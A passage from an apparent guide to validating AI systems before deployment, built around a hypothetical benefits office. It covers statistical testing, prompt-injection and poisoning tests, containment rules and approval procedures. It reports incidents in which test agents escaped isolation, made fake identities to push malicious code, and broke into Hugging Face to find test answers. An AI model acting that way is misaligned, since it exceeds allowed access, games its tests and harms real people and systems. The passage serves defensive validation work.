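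Agents need further tests because they take actions. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists three additional concerns: the agent's reliability, its scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools), and the setup of the sandbox (the isolated environment used for testing).

For the benefits office's payments agent, the sandbox would contain a copy of the payment system with invented claimants. The validators send emails asking for changes, then compare the whole database before and after. They shouldn't rely on the agent's report, since it may say that the agent updated Maria Lopez's bank account when it changed the account of another Maria Lopez. Some test requests should lack a claimant number. In other tests, the database should save a change but return an error, which might lead the agent to make the change twice. The validators also check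 that the agent asks a person for help when a request is unclear and stops at 50 changes a day.

Repeated runs are particularly useful for finding out whether an agent's failures are confined to certain tasks. An agent with a 90% success rate might fail the same tenth of tasks every time, or it might fail any task one time in ten. In the first case, the office could give those tasks to staff. In the second, no category of tasks is safe to leave to the agent, so the office would need to check every change.

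### A published example: police facial recognition

British police use facial recognition software to compare images, such as those from security cameras, with photographs taken of people in custody. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports an independent test of the Cognitec software used for these searches. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images. The person was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914.

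The software returns possible matches that score above an adjustable similarity threshold. At a lower threshold, it finds more of the right people but also returns more false matches.

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, everyone | False matches, White people | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
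| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the average of 2.7% gives almost no idea of either group's results. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so even an average for all Black people would have hidden much of the problem.

The laboratory gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the 2.7% average, about twice what 3,914 unrelated searches would give. This is presumably because each volunteer appeared in several photographs, and someone who resembles a stranger in one will often do so in the others. Validators in the benefits office should likewise not treat several claims from one claimant as unrelated.

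The laboratory's criterion for equity is more questionable. It considers a system equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A smaller test would find fewer significant differences, so a system could look fairer simply because the laboratory tested it on fewer people. It is better to decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable and then collect enough data to detect it.

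The test came late, as police had been using facial recognition on this database since 2013 and had upgraded it in 2021. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million images, roughly a hundred times as many images as in the test. A larger database creates more chances for a false match, so the real false-match rates at a given threshold may well be higher. The Home Office points out that a trained user and an investigating officer must examine any possible match, but the laboratory didn't test how well they do this.

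The laboratory also tested the planned replacement with the same volunteers before police started using it. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 (on a different scale from Cognitec's). Outside that range, results differed between groups. At a threshold of 7,727, for example, the software found the right person in 95.3% of searches for Black men and 90.2% for Black women. The favourable result therefore applies only to certain settings. The photographs were also mostly clear, while police may have to work with blurry doorbell footage. The Home Office sensibly planned an operational test for early 2026.

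Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* summarises the laboratory's 2026 test of software that scans live video. The laboratory assessed fairness with watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 images, and found no significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds. Using two sizes helps police judge whether the results apply to their own watchlists.

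### Common errors

People are most tempted to change a limit when a system has just missed it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police successfully lobbied to use a biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Finding suspects is a legitimate aim, but the police should have stated beforehand how many matches they needed and how many false ones they would accept.

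Repeating a test until the system passes makes a system that should fail more likely to pass. Suppose a benefits office required only a measured error rate below 3% on 600 eligible claims. A system with a true error rate of 3.5% would pass about 22% of the time. If the owner could try three times with different claims, it would pass at least once about 53% of the time. Validators should therefore report every attempt.

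Averages can also hide harm caused by a repair. If the owner cut wrongful refusals from 24 to 21 out of 600, the overall rate would fall from 4.0% to 3.5%. But those 21 might include 15 translated claims, up from 12, which would make the system worse for people it already served badly.

Stale data is easy to overlook because a test that uses it can still run without errors. If the office began accepting translated evidence last spring, claims from two years ago would contain none, and the owner could test thousands of them without finding the translation problem. Validators should list any changes in forms, rules, software or claimants since the newest test case.

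Owners sometimes also leave out cases that the system couldn't process. In the facial recognition tests, the laboratory counted an unreadable photograph as a search that returned no match, which lowered the score. The benefits validators should treat unprocessed claims similarly. If the system crashes on 15 of the 600 eligible claims, they should report that those 15 claimants are still waiting for a decision.

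## How the security validation is done

Attackers look for an input that works and then reuse it, so a fault that looks negligible in the technical validation can still be serious. The security validators need to know what an attacker could reach through the system, how hard that would be, and how soon the office would notice.

### Mapping the system and its attackers

The validators first compare the system diagram in the handover package with the running system. For each part, they list what it can read, change, and trigger elsewhere. The owner describes the benefits system as software that reads a claim and writes a recommendation. The validators find that its account can open all 200,000 claim files from the past five years, because a developer once needed old cases for testing. They also find that an approval recommendation automatically creates a draft payment order, which a caseworker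 can release with one click.

The map should include the services around the model. For example, the translation software processes every medical letter written in another language, and the error logs may contain whole pages of evidence.

The validators then list who might attack the system and why.

| Who | What they want | What they can already reach |
|---|---|---|
| A claimant | Approval of their own claim | The documents they upload |
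| A fraud ring | Many false approvals | Dozens of claims, and the outcome of each |
| A data thief | Medical records to sell or use for blackmail | The public upload page |
| A dishonest employee | A friend's approval, or records to sell | A working account |
| Someone who has broken into a supplier | Access to all of the supplier's customers | Updates to the model or other software |

This list helps them decide what to test first. A single claimant gets one or two attempts and learns little from a refusal, but a fraud ring that files 50 claims can vary the documents and compare the outcomes.

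### Access rights, suppliers and model files

The validators check whether each account needs the permissions it has. The benefits system needs to open the claim it is working on, but not the other 199,999 files. People's accounts need the same check, because a contractor who left in March may still be able to log in.

For each outside model, component and service on the owner's supplier list, the validators ask who can change it, how the office would find out about a change, and which claims the supplier can see. The map should include any vendor with a maintenance account on the live system, just as it includes the caseworkers.

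Some model file formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the file, so the office can require formats that hold only data and open new files on an isolated machine first. It can also compare a file's digital fingerprint with the one its publisher lists. A match means nobody changed the file after publication, but somebody may have tampered with the model's training before then.

### The Binance theft

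In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attackers infected one engineer's computer through a sham coding test. On 20 October, they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they ran a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets, and emptied the first five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

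The AI tool was only one part of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the rest used familiar methods, including the abuse of an over-broad permission, and that "none of it required a model." But EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that co-CEO Yi He admitted the company had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), she said that over-broad access granted while introducing internal AI tools may have contributed to the theft, although investigators had not established the final technical cause.

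It is not publicly known how Binance reviewed the tool before the theft, or whether anyone outside the team that built it did so. The theft therefore can't show that a security review failed or that a better one would have prevented it, but it does show how much money an internal tool can put at risk. An organisation that classifies AI only by the decisions it affects might well have classified this tool as minor, and nobody would have tested what a thief could do with it.

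### Testing the ordinary software

Attackers often don't need to fool a model. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker used stolen credentials to get into several devices that had weak passwords and no second login check.

The benefits validators therefore test the login page, look for missing security updates, and check whether one claimant can open another's file or an outsider can reach the backups. They test the program that turns uploaded letters into text especially carefully, because it constantly opens files from strangers. It should have no access to the claims database or the internet, which limits what an attacker can do after taking it over.

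### Testing the AI-specific weaknesses

Some attacks exploit how a model interprets its input. An attacker might alter an image slightly so that a model misreads it, or use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document that a language model will process. The benefits model receives both the office's instructions and the claimant's letters as text, and it can't reliably determine which text to follow.

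To test for prompt injection, the validators take 300 claims that specialists have judged ineligible and plant instructions in the supporting documents, varying the wording and position. They also run each claim without the planted text, so that they don't mistake ordinary variation in the model's output for successful attacks.

Poisoned data is training material that someone has manipulated to change how a model behaves. In October 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, suggested that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. If the benefits office retrains its system every year on caseworkers' decisions, a corrupt caseworker could use false approvals to train it to approve claims it should reject. Tests alone may not reveal this, because the problem may appear only with an input that no tester tries. The validators should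 also check who can add or edit training examples, and whether the office records where each one came from.

To test for leaks safely, the validators add invented claimants with distinctive details to a copy of the database, then try to make the system reveal those details to someone other than the claimant. If an invented name appears, they have clear evidence of a leak without exposing a real person's records. If the developers trained the model on real claims, the validators also check whether it repeats passages from them.

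To find excessive permissions, a tester uses the system's own account to attempt actions that should be impossible, such as opening an unrelated claim or releasing a payment. Asking the model to do these things is a weaker test because it may refuse one request and comply with the same request worded differently. If the account lacks permission, the action fails however the request is worded.

### What a 2% success rate means

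The planted instructions change the benefits system's recommendation in 6 of the 300 tests, an attack success rate of 2%. That sounds low, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

With a 2% success rate, a fraud ring that makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, so the chance over 50 attempts could be anywhere from 37% to 89%.

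Validators should also check the assumption of independence. Suppose they used 30 wordings on ten claims each, and all six successes came from one wording. An attacker who knew that wording would succeed about 60% of the time, while the other 29 might be useless. Validators should therefore report which attacks worked as well as how many, and treat any attack that works repeatedly as serious, even if the overall success rate is tiny.

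### Logging, shutdown and recovery

After an attack, the office will need to know which claims it affected. The validators pick one of their own successful attacks and ask the operations team to reconstruct it from the logs, including the documents, the system's output and the version that was running. The system and its administrators should not be able to alter those logs. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers removed traces of their first break-in. Binance's first public account, *Security Incident Update*, suggested that the attack may have involved one engineer's laptop. Four days later, the company's investigators described a campaign that had started in June and involved several employees' devices.

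The validators should also rehearse a shutdown without telling staff the exact time. Greig reports that Binance lost time during the theft because it had to work out special procedures for revoking access. The benefits office handles about 160 claims per working day, so if it takes three working days to find someone with the authority to turn the system off, an attacker could affect another 480 claims.

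Turning the system off is only practical if the office can carry on without it. Handling 160 claims a day at 40 minutes each would take about 14 full-time caseworkers. If the office has reassigned most of its caseworkers, managers may hesitate to shut the system down even when they suspect an attack. GAO similarly suggests having a simpler tool or manual procedure that can take over critical cybersecurity work that relies on AI.

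### Re-testing after a fix

The owner limits the system's access to one claim at a time, adds a filter for planted instructions, and separates the claimant's documents more clearly from the office's instructions. The validators repeat the 300 tests, and no attack succeeds.

A result of 0 successes in 300 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1%, by the rule of three introduced earlier. At that rate, a ring that makes 50 attempts could have up to a 39% chance of getting at least one claim through.

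| Attempts | Rate of 2% | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% | 18% |

The validators would need about 2,900 tests without a successful attack to show, with about 95% confidence, that the chance of at least one attack succeeding in 50 attempts is no more than 5%. This is feasible with automated tests, but the result would apply only to attacks like the ones they tried.

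A real attacker will change tactics when a fix blocks the old ones, and the owner may have tuned the filter to the 300 test documents. In an experiment NIST published in January 2025, the strongest existing attack hijacked an AI agent in 11% of tests, but after a team developed new attacks against that particular model, the strongest succeeded in 81%. Models have changed a great deal since then, but so have attacks, and in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique for getting past the safeguards of even the best-defended systems.

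The validators should therefore repeat the six successful attacks, run the full set again, and then give testers who know how the fix works several days to defeat it. The technical team also needs to rerun some ordinary claims to check that the new filter hasn't lowered accuracy.

Since testing can't prove that no attack will succeed, the office also has to limit what an attacker can gain from a successful one. With the system's original access, one well-placed instruction might have exposed 200,000 files. Now it could expose only the claim the attacker submitted. For false approvals, the office could require a caseworker to confirm the medical evidence with the doctor before releasing the first payment.

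Detection helps even when it misses most attacks. Suppose the true success rate is 1%, each attempt has a 10% chance of triggering an alert, and the office blocks all of the ring's claims after an alert. The ring's chance of getting at least one claim through in 50 attempts falls from 39% to about 8%. This works only if the office can link the claims, for example through a shared bank account or doctor's signature.

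### When the test itself does harm

Security testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, sometimes with the normal safeguards turned off. If they connect the test to real systems, they can hurt people outside it. In a mild case, the benefits validators might run their 300 planted claims on the live system by mistake. If caseworkers then pay six of those claims at $1,200 a month each, the office loses $7,200 in the first month.

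AI agents can do much more damage. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test in July 2026 in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It turned off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July.

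AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The agents had used the internet connection that AISI gave them, and none had tried to break out of the test environment. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

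Mistakes in some of the task instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within its rules. Nobody had also told the agents to leave real people alone, though a warning might not have been enough. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning, published by AISI, in which the agent considered it likely that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real". The agent still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. In August, AISI was not yet certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real. In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why the model had pursued the attack.

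On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet during the test. They had no direct connection, but they could install software through an internal package service that had one. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet.

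In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) describes earlier warnings. In May, agents had used the package service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the package service crashed on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the known routes, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet, which a re-test of only the old routes would have missed.

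The agents then looked for the answers to their test. They used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, along with flaws in the platform's software. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. As with the benefits office's document converter, they got in through ordinary software that processes files from strangers.

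Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI only connected the attack with its own test on 20 July. The disclosure reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff had to switch to a model they could run themselves. Other organisations could set up such a model before they need it.

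Unsolvable tasks seem to have contributed to both incidents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

### Containing a test

Validators can draw some practical rules for a test environment from these incidents.

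- Try to get out before the test begins. In four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, the testers told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. An instruction or a diagram is no proof of isolation, so someone should attempt the forbidden connections, including indirect ones through shared services.
- Block internet access by default. When a test needs it, list the permitted sites and have someone outside the test team approve the list.
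- Separate the runs. Agents shouldn't share credentials or storage, because one agent's discovery can then become every agent's starting point.
- Use invented people, accounts and money. The benefits office's payments agent should never hold a password that works on the real payment system.
- Check that a permitted solution exists, and let the agent report that it is stuck without losing marks. State the limits in its instructions, but don't rely on it to obey them.
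- Watch the test while it runs. The person watching needs the authority to stop it, and should do so when an alert has no clear explanation. OpenAI's staff had a reason to stop on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face.
- Keep the logs where the agent can't change them, and decide beforehand whom to call if something gets out. Afterwards, remove test accounts and planted documents so that they don't end up in live queues or training data.

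Under strict containment, an agent without internet access may look less capable than one a real attacker would use, which is why AISI allowed internet access. Copies of outside websites and services can restore some of the realism, but they take time to build. The benefits office can easily choose strict containment because its payments agent needs only email and a copy of one database.

The validators should also test the exact configuration that the office will deploy. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and software used in its products. A test with those safeguards is a better guide to normal use. A test without them shows what could happen if they fail, but it needs stronger containment.

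### How this fits the official requirements

For a US agency, most of this work belongs in the security assessment that precedes an authorisation to operate. Assessors normally test controls from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue that covers areas such as access, logging, suppliers and incident response. These checks may not reveal whether the model can be tricked, so the agency should add the AI-specific tests to the assessment plan before the assessment begins.

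NIST's AI 100-2 classifies attacks on AI and works well as a checklist for those tests. It covers manipulated inputs, poisoning, privacy attacks and prompt injection, and NIST warns that the known defences have limits. NIST has also been drafting overlays that adapt the control catalogue to particular kinds of AI system.

In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data or model components, manipulated inputs, and attacks on confidentiality. The provider of a benefits system may assess its own compliance, so the law won't guarantee that anyone independent has tested the system by attacking it.

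The European standards body ETSI goes somewhat further in EN 304 223, its baseline security standard for AI. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. Organisations that operate an AI system must test it before deployment, and "should" use independent security testers with relevant skills. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so an organisation can follow EN 304 223 without using independent testers.

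Neither Article 15 nor the ETSI standard sets a maximum attack success rate, and the experts GAO consulted found no widely accepted criteria for judging the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI. The benefits office therefore has to choose its own limit before testing, preferably for a realistic number of attempts by a particular kind of attacker. If it allows a fraud ring at most a 5% chance of success over 50 attempts, the clean re-test of 300 documents is not enough evidence that the system meets the limit. The validators should record this as an open finding, along with the permission limits and alerts meant to contain the risk. In a US agency, the owner would then add any remaining weakness to a plan with dates for fixing it, and the authorising official would read that plan before deciding whether to sign.

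## Approval, refusal and re-validation after changes

The benefits office's validators have found faults in a system that could still help many claimants. The official now has to decide whether to release it, and the decision is easier if the office agreed before testing which kinds of fault would stop a release.

### Severity

Validators rate each finding by how many people the fault could harm, how badly, whether the office could undo the harm, and how soon anyone would notice. Four levels of severity are usually enough.

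| Severity | Meaning | Example from the benefits office | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Serious harm to many people, or a damaging attack that works repeatedly | The system's account could open 200,000 claim files | No release until the validators have re-tested the repair |
| High | The system misses a limit, or the tests can't show that it meets it | Wrongful refusals of 4.0%, with an interval that includes the 3% limit | Blocks the affected function |
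| Medium | A real defect that a safeguard can contain | Bad faxes would cause about 170 wrongful refusal recommendations a year | Release possible if caseworkers handle faxed claims until the owner fixes the fault |
| Low | Little effect on anyone | Some reasons cite an old form number | The owner fixes it in ordinary maintenance |

Validators should rate the combined effect of faults as well as each fault separately. Suppose a system wrongly recommends refusing 2% of eligible claimants, and three medium faults each add half a percentage point. The total, 3.5%, would exceed the 3% limit, even though no single fault would block approval.

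The test of wrongful refusals didn't give a clear pass or fail. Kalkar and colleagues argue that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid result, so that nobody can gain by withholding information from validators. When deciding whether to approve a system, this result should count as a provisional refusal. Otherwise, the easiest way to get a doubtful system approved would be to test it on very few claims.

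### The owner's reply

Before the official decides, the owner should have a fixed period, such as ten working days, to reply to the findings. The owner can correct facts, dispute a finding with evidence or repair the defect, but can't delete a finding or change its severity. For each serious defect, Kalkar and colleagues want validators to state what evidence would show that the owner has fixed it. The validators then re-test the repair and check that it hasn't broken anything else. If the two sides disagree on a technical point, it goes for review to experts who took no part in the original test. Any unresolved disagreement stays on the record.

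Suppose the owner argues that 5 of the 24 people its system would have wrongly refused were not eligible after all, and the specialists agree. The rate falls to 19 out of 595, or 3.2%, but the 95% interval still runs from 2.1% to 4.9%, so the finding stands. The owner has no reason to question the answers that favour it, so the specialists should re-examine a random sample of those too. Otherwise, nearly every correction will make the system look better.

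The official can then approve the system, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. Each condition needs a test, a responsible person, a deadline, and a consequence for missing it. A condition such as "The owner will continue to improve translation" has none of these, so the owner could claim to be meeting it for years.

### Vetoes and written overrides

A veto protects validators from pressure because an owner with a launch date can't have their decision overruled. But validators are not much affected by delays, so they may refuse too often. A veto can also make them timid. If a "high" rating automatically stops a project that the head of the office has already announced, validators may be tempted to write "medium".

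A senior official who can overrule the validators can weigh a system's defects against the harm of waiting. But if overruling them became routine, they would lose the standing they need to challenge developers effectively. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the earlier US guidance for banks dealt in detail with separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. The looser guidance that replaced it doesn't cover these in the same detail, so banks have more reason to write such protections into their own rules.

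In most organisations, the validators' refusal should probably stand unless a senior official outside the owner's reporting line overrules it in writing. The official should name the findings being overridden, give reasons and add safeguards, and the override should expire within a few months. Nobody should be able to override a critical finding. The organisation should count overrides. If the official has overruled 9 of the last 12 refusals, either the validators are too strict or the approval process isn't working, and someone more senior should find out which.

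Emergencies need a separate rule. When a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve expects it to explain the model's limitations to the people involved and to consider controls such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

### Who should sign

The owner should sign a statement confirming that the handover package was complete and committing to operate the agreed safeguards. The owner shouldn't accept the residual risk alone, because it would then be judging its own work under pressure to launch.

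According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assign four responsibilities for the most serious risks from their models: owning the risk, supporting and monitoring its management, overseeing it, and providing assurance. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't cover a benefits office, but the division is useful there too, because an owner who signs the approval alone both owns the risk and oversees it.

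A good signer in the benefits office would be a deputy director in charge of both claims and appeals, who would gain from faster decisions but also have to deal with the wrong ones. This fits OMB's preference for someone accountable for the mission outcome, provided that person ranks above the owner. In a federal agency, a second official may sign the security authorisation. Each official should read the other's file, in case one is relying on a safeguard that the other has let the owner postpone.

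The signed statement should quantify the risk the official is accepting, for example, "I accept that caseworkers may see about 80 wrong approval recommendations by the end of July." A general statement such as "I accept the residual risk" is easier to sign without thinking.

### When the two teams disagree

The benefits office's two teams disagree about a compromise that would let the system recommend approvals but not refusals. The technical team favours it because its most serious findings concern refusals. The security team objects that fraud rings want false approvals, and that this release would keep the part of the system most worth attacking.

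The official shouldn't average these views, because the teams are worried about different harms to different people. It is safer to start from the higher severity rating and ask the team that gave it which safeguards would lower it. The security team would accept the compromise if approval recommendations no longer created draft payment orders and caseworkers confirmed the medical evidence with a doctor before the first payment.

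The teams may also disagree about a repair. Suppose the new filter for planted instructions deletes genuine text from 1% of honest claims, which would affect 240 eligible people a year. The technical team wants to remove the filter and the security team wants to keep it. The owner can satisfy both by having the filter send suspicious claims to a caseworker with the text intact. If no solution satisfies both teams, the official should see each team's opinion in its own words, since a merged summary might hide the disagreement.

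### The decision on the benefits system

The official refuses full release because translated claims did much worse than others, and the tests haven't yet shown that wrongful refusals are below 3% or that the system meets the security limit.

Instead, the official approves a limited release from 1 February to 31 July 2027. The system may handle up to 5,000 randomly chosen claims, a quarter of the office's caseload over six months, and may recommend only approvals. When it would recommend refusal or closer review, the claim goes to a caseworker without a recommendation. Caseworkers might guess from a missing recommendation that the system didn't favor approval, so the software also hides one in five approval recommendations at random. This makes the guess less reliable but doesn't prevent it.

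The system still records the refusals it would have recommended, and specialists compare them with their own decisions. This lets the office collect the missing evidence without showing caseworkers any wrongful refusals. The owner must replace the translation software before 1 February. If the owner changes the system again after that, the affected counts restart from zero.

| Condition for a wider release | Test | Responsible | Date |
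|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals are below 3% | At most 45 among 2,000 eligible new claimants | Head of technical validation | 30 June 2027 |
| Translated claims are at most two points worse | Compare about 500 translated claims with 1,500 others; the whole 95% interval for the gap must be below two points | System owner for repairs, technical validators for the test | 30 June 2027 |
| A fraud ring has at most a 5% chance of success in 50 attempts | No success in 2,900 automated attacks, or in five days of attacks by testers who know the defences | Head of security validation | 30 April 2027 |
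| At most 4% of approvals are wrong | Specialists recheck 1,000 claims approved on the system's recommendation and find at most 27 errors | Head of payments | 30 June 2027 |
| Caseworkers notice bad recommendations | They catch at least 40 of 60 invented errors, half of them wrong approvals in their normal work and half wrong refusals in a separate trial | Head of claims | 31 May 2027 |

The fourth condition exists because wrongful approvals are the main new risk. In the technical validation, 400 of the 1,000 fresh claims came from ineligible people, and the system recommended approving 20 of those 400, or 5%. The limited release will include about 2,000 claims from ineligible people, so the system would probably recommend approving about 100, and caseworkers would see about 80 of those recommendations. If they followed every one, the office would be overpaying $96,000 a month by the end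 of July. Some people would later have to repay money they had already spent.

The release could also delay honest claimants. If the system still handles translated claims badly, more of them will go to caseworkers without a recommendation and may wait longer. The office therefore measures waiting times for each group and keeps enough caseworkers to process every claim by hand.

If the system meets all five conditions, it goes back to the official for a new decision, and the release doesn't widen automatically. If it misses any of them, the approval expires on 31 July and caseworkers take over all the claims.

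### Waivers under M-25-21

Accepting a risk is different from getting a waiver. OMB doesn't set a maximum error rate, so a federal official wouldn't need a waiver to accept the risk of a system that wrongly refuses 4% of eligible people. An agency does need a waiver to skip a required practice, such as testing before deployment.

Only the agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver, and the officer may not delegate this decision. Each waiver covers a specific AI application or component. The officer must first determine in writing, from a risk assessment of that system in its context, that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

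A waiver would be reasonable if, for example, a flood had cut off several towns and an agency had software that could find stranded people in aerial photographs, because people could die during weeks of testing. A missed launch date doesn't meet either ground for a waiver, though an agency could probably interpret "critical agency operations" quite broadly.

The chief AI officer must certify every year that the waiver is still valid and reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly, and may revoke it at any time. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer must report its scope, justification and supporting evidence to OMB. The agency must also publish a summary and justification as far as the law allows, or state publicly that it has no active waivers. Brookings notes that the explicit duty to publish is new. An agency that neither follows a required practice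 nor has a waiver must safely stop using the AI.

These rules have some gaps. OMB receives the report but doesn't have to approve the waiver, and there is no limit on renewals. The chief AI officer's job also includes promoting AI adoption, which may make it harder to refuse a waiver. Publication therefore matters because it lets outsiders at least question a weak justification.

### Making software enforce the gate

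A signed form doesn't stop an engineer from releasing the wrong version by mistake, but the software that installs new versions can.

1. When testing starts, the software calculates a digital fingerprint of each part of the system, including the model file, prompts, filters, settings and permissions. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint.
2. The approval record lists these fingerprints, along with the permitted use, the conditions and the expiry date. The official signs it with a digital key that the owner can't use.
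3. Before each release, the software recalculates the fingerprints and compares them with the record. It refuses to release the system if anything differs, the signature is invalid or the approval has expired.
4. The software repeats the check every day on the running system, in case someone has changed a prompt or permission since the release.

Software can also enforce the conditions. In the benefits office, a small program outside the model removes every refusal recommendation and stops after 5,000 claims, so these limits hold whatever the model does.

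The owner's team shouldn't control the release software, and there should be no other way to install a new version. Security validators can test this by trying to release a harmless but unapproved version. In an emergency, two people outside the owner's team could jointly allow a release for 48 hours, with an automatic report to the approving official.

These checks show only that the office is running what the official approved. They are weaker for a vendor-hosted model, because the office can't fingerprint a file it never receives. The office can record the version name the vendor reports and rerun its 200 stored claims every week, but it could still miss a small change.

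### What ends an approval

Every approval should have an expiry date, even if nobody plans to change anything. A year is a reasonable maximum for the benefits system, since claimants, medical forms and attack methods all change. Under M-25-21, agencies must schedule periodic reassessments and say what they will reassess after a significant modification.

OMB defines a significant modification as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context of its use, that meaningfully changes its impact, "rendering prior evaluations, training, or documentation misleading". This can happen without any change to the software. For example, if a new law lets people with temporary injuries apply for benefits, the system will receive kinds of evidence that nobody tested it on.

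Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The law treats the modified system as a new one that needs a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that, under general EU product guidance, providers don't have to repeat tests of anything the change didn't affect. If someone other than the original provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, they become its provider and take on the legal duties.

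The two definitions could lead to different results for the new applicants. OMB's clearly covers a change in the context of use, but the EU's requires a change to the system, so an influx of new claimants might not qualify on its own. The EU also exempts changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance. CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A plan that permits "regular model improvements" would exempt almost any change, so validators should insist on named types of change and numerical limits.

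A vendor's silent update is particularly awkward because the office may not know that its approval has ended. In FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use announced that providers would no longer need the government's permission to improve their services. They can notify it instead. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the notice depends on the type of change:

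- For routine maintenance, providers don't have to give formal notice.
- For an "adaptive" change, such as adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services, they must give notice within 10 business days after finishing.
- For a "transformative" change, such as a new AI feature that trains on federal data, they must announce their initial plans at least 30 business days before starting.

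If a provider added a model and switched the benefits office to it immediately, the office could process 1,600 claims before the notice arrived. The provider might not send a notice at all, because FedRAMP's definition of significant change concerns "the security or privacy posture of a system". A new model could double the number of wrongful refusals without affecting either. The notice clause in the office's contract should therefore cover every model change, and the office should be able to keep the old version until validators have tested the new one.

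An incident should suspend the approval for the affected function immediately, even if the cause is still unknown. If several claims with the same forged doctor's signature get through, the office should stop showing approval recommendations that day. The official can restore them once the validators have reproduced the attack and tested the repair.

### Which tests to repeat

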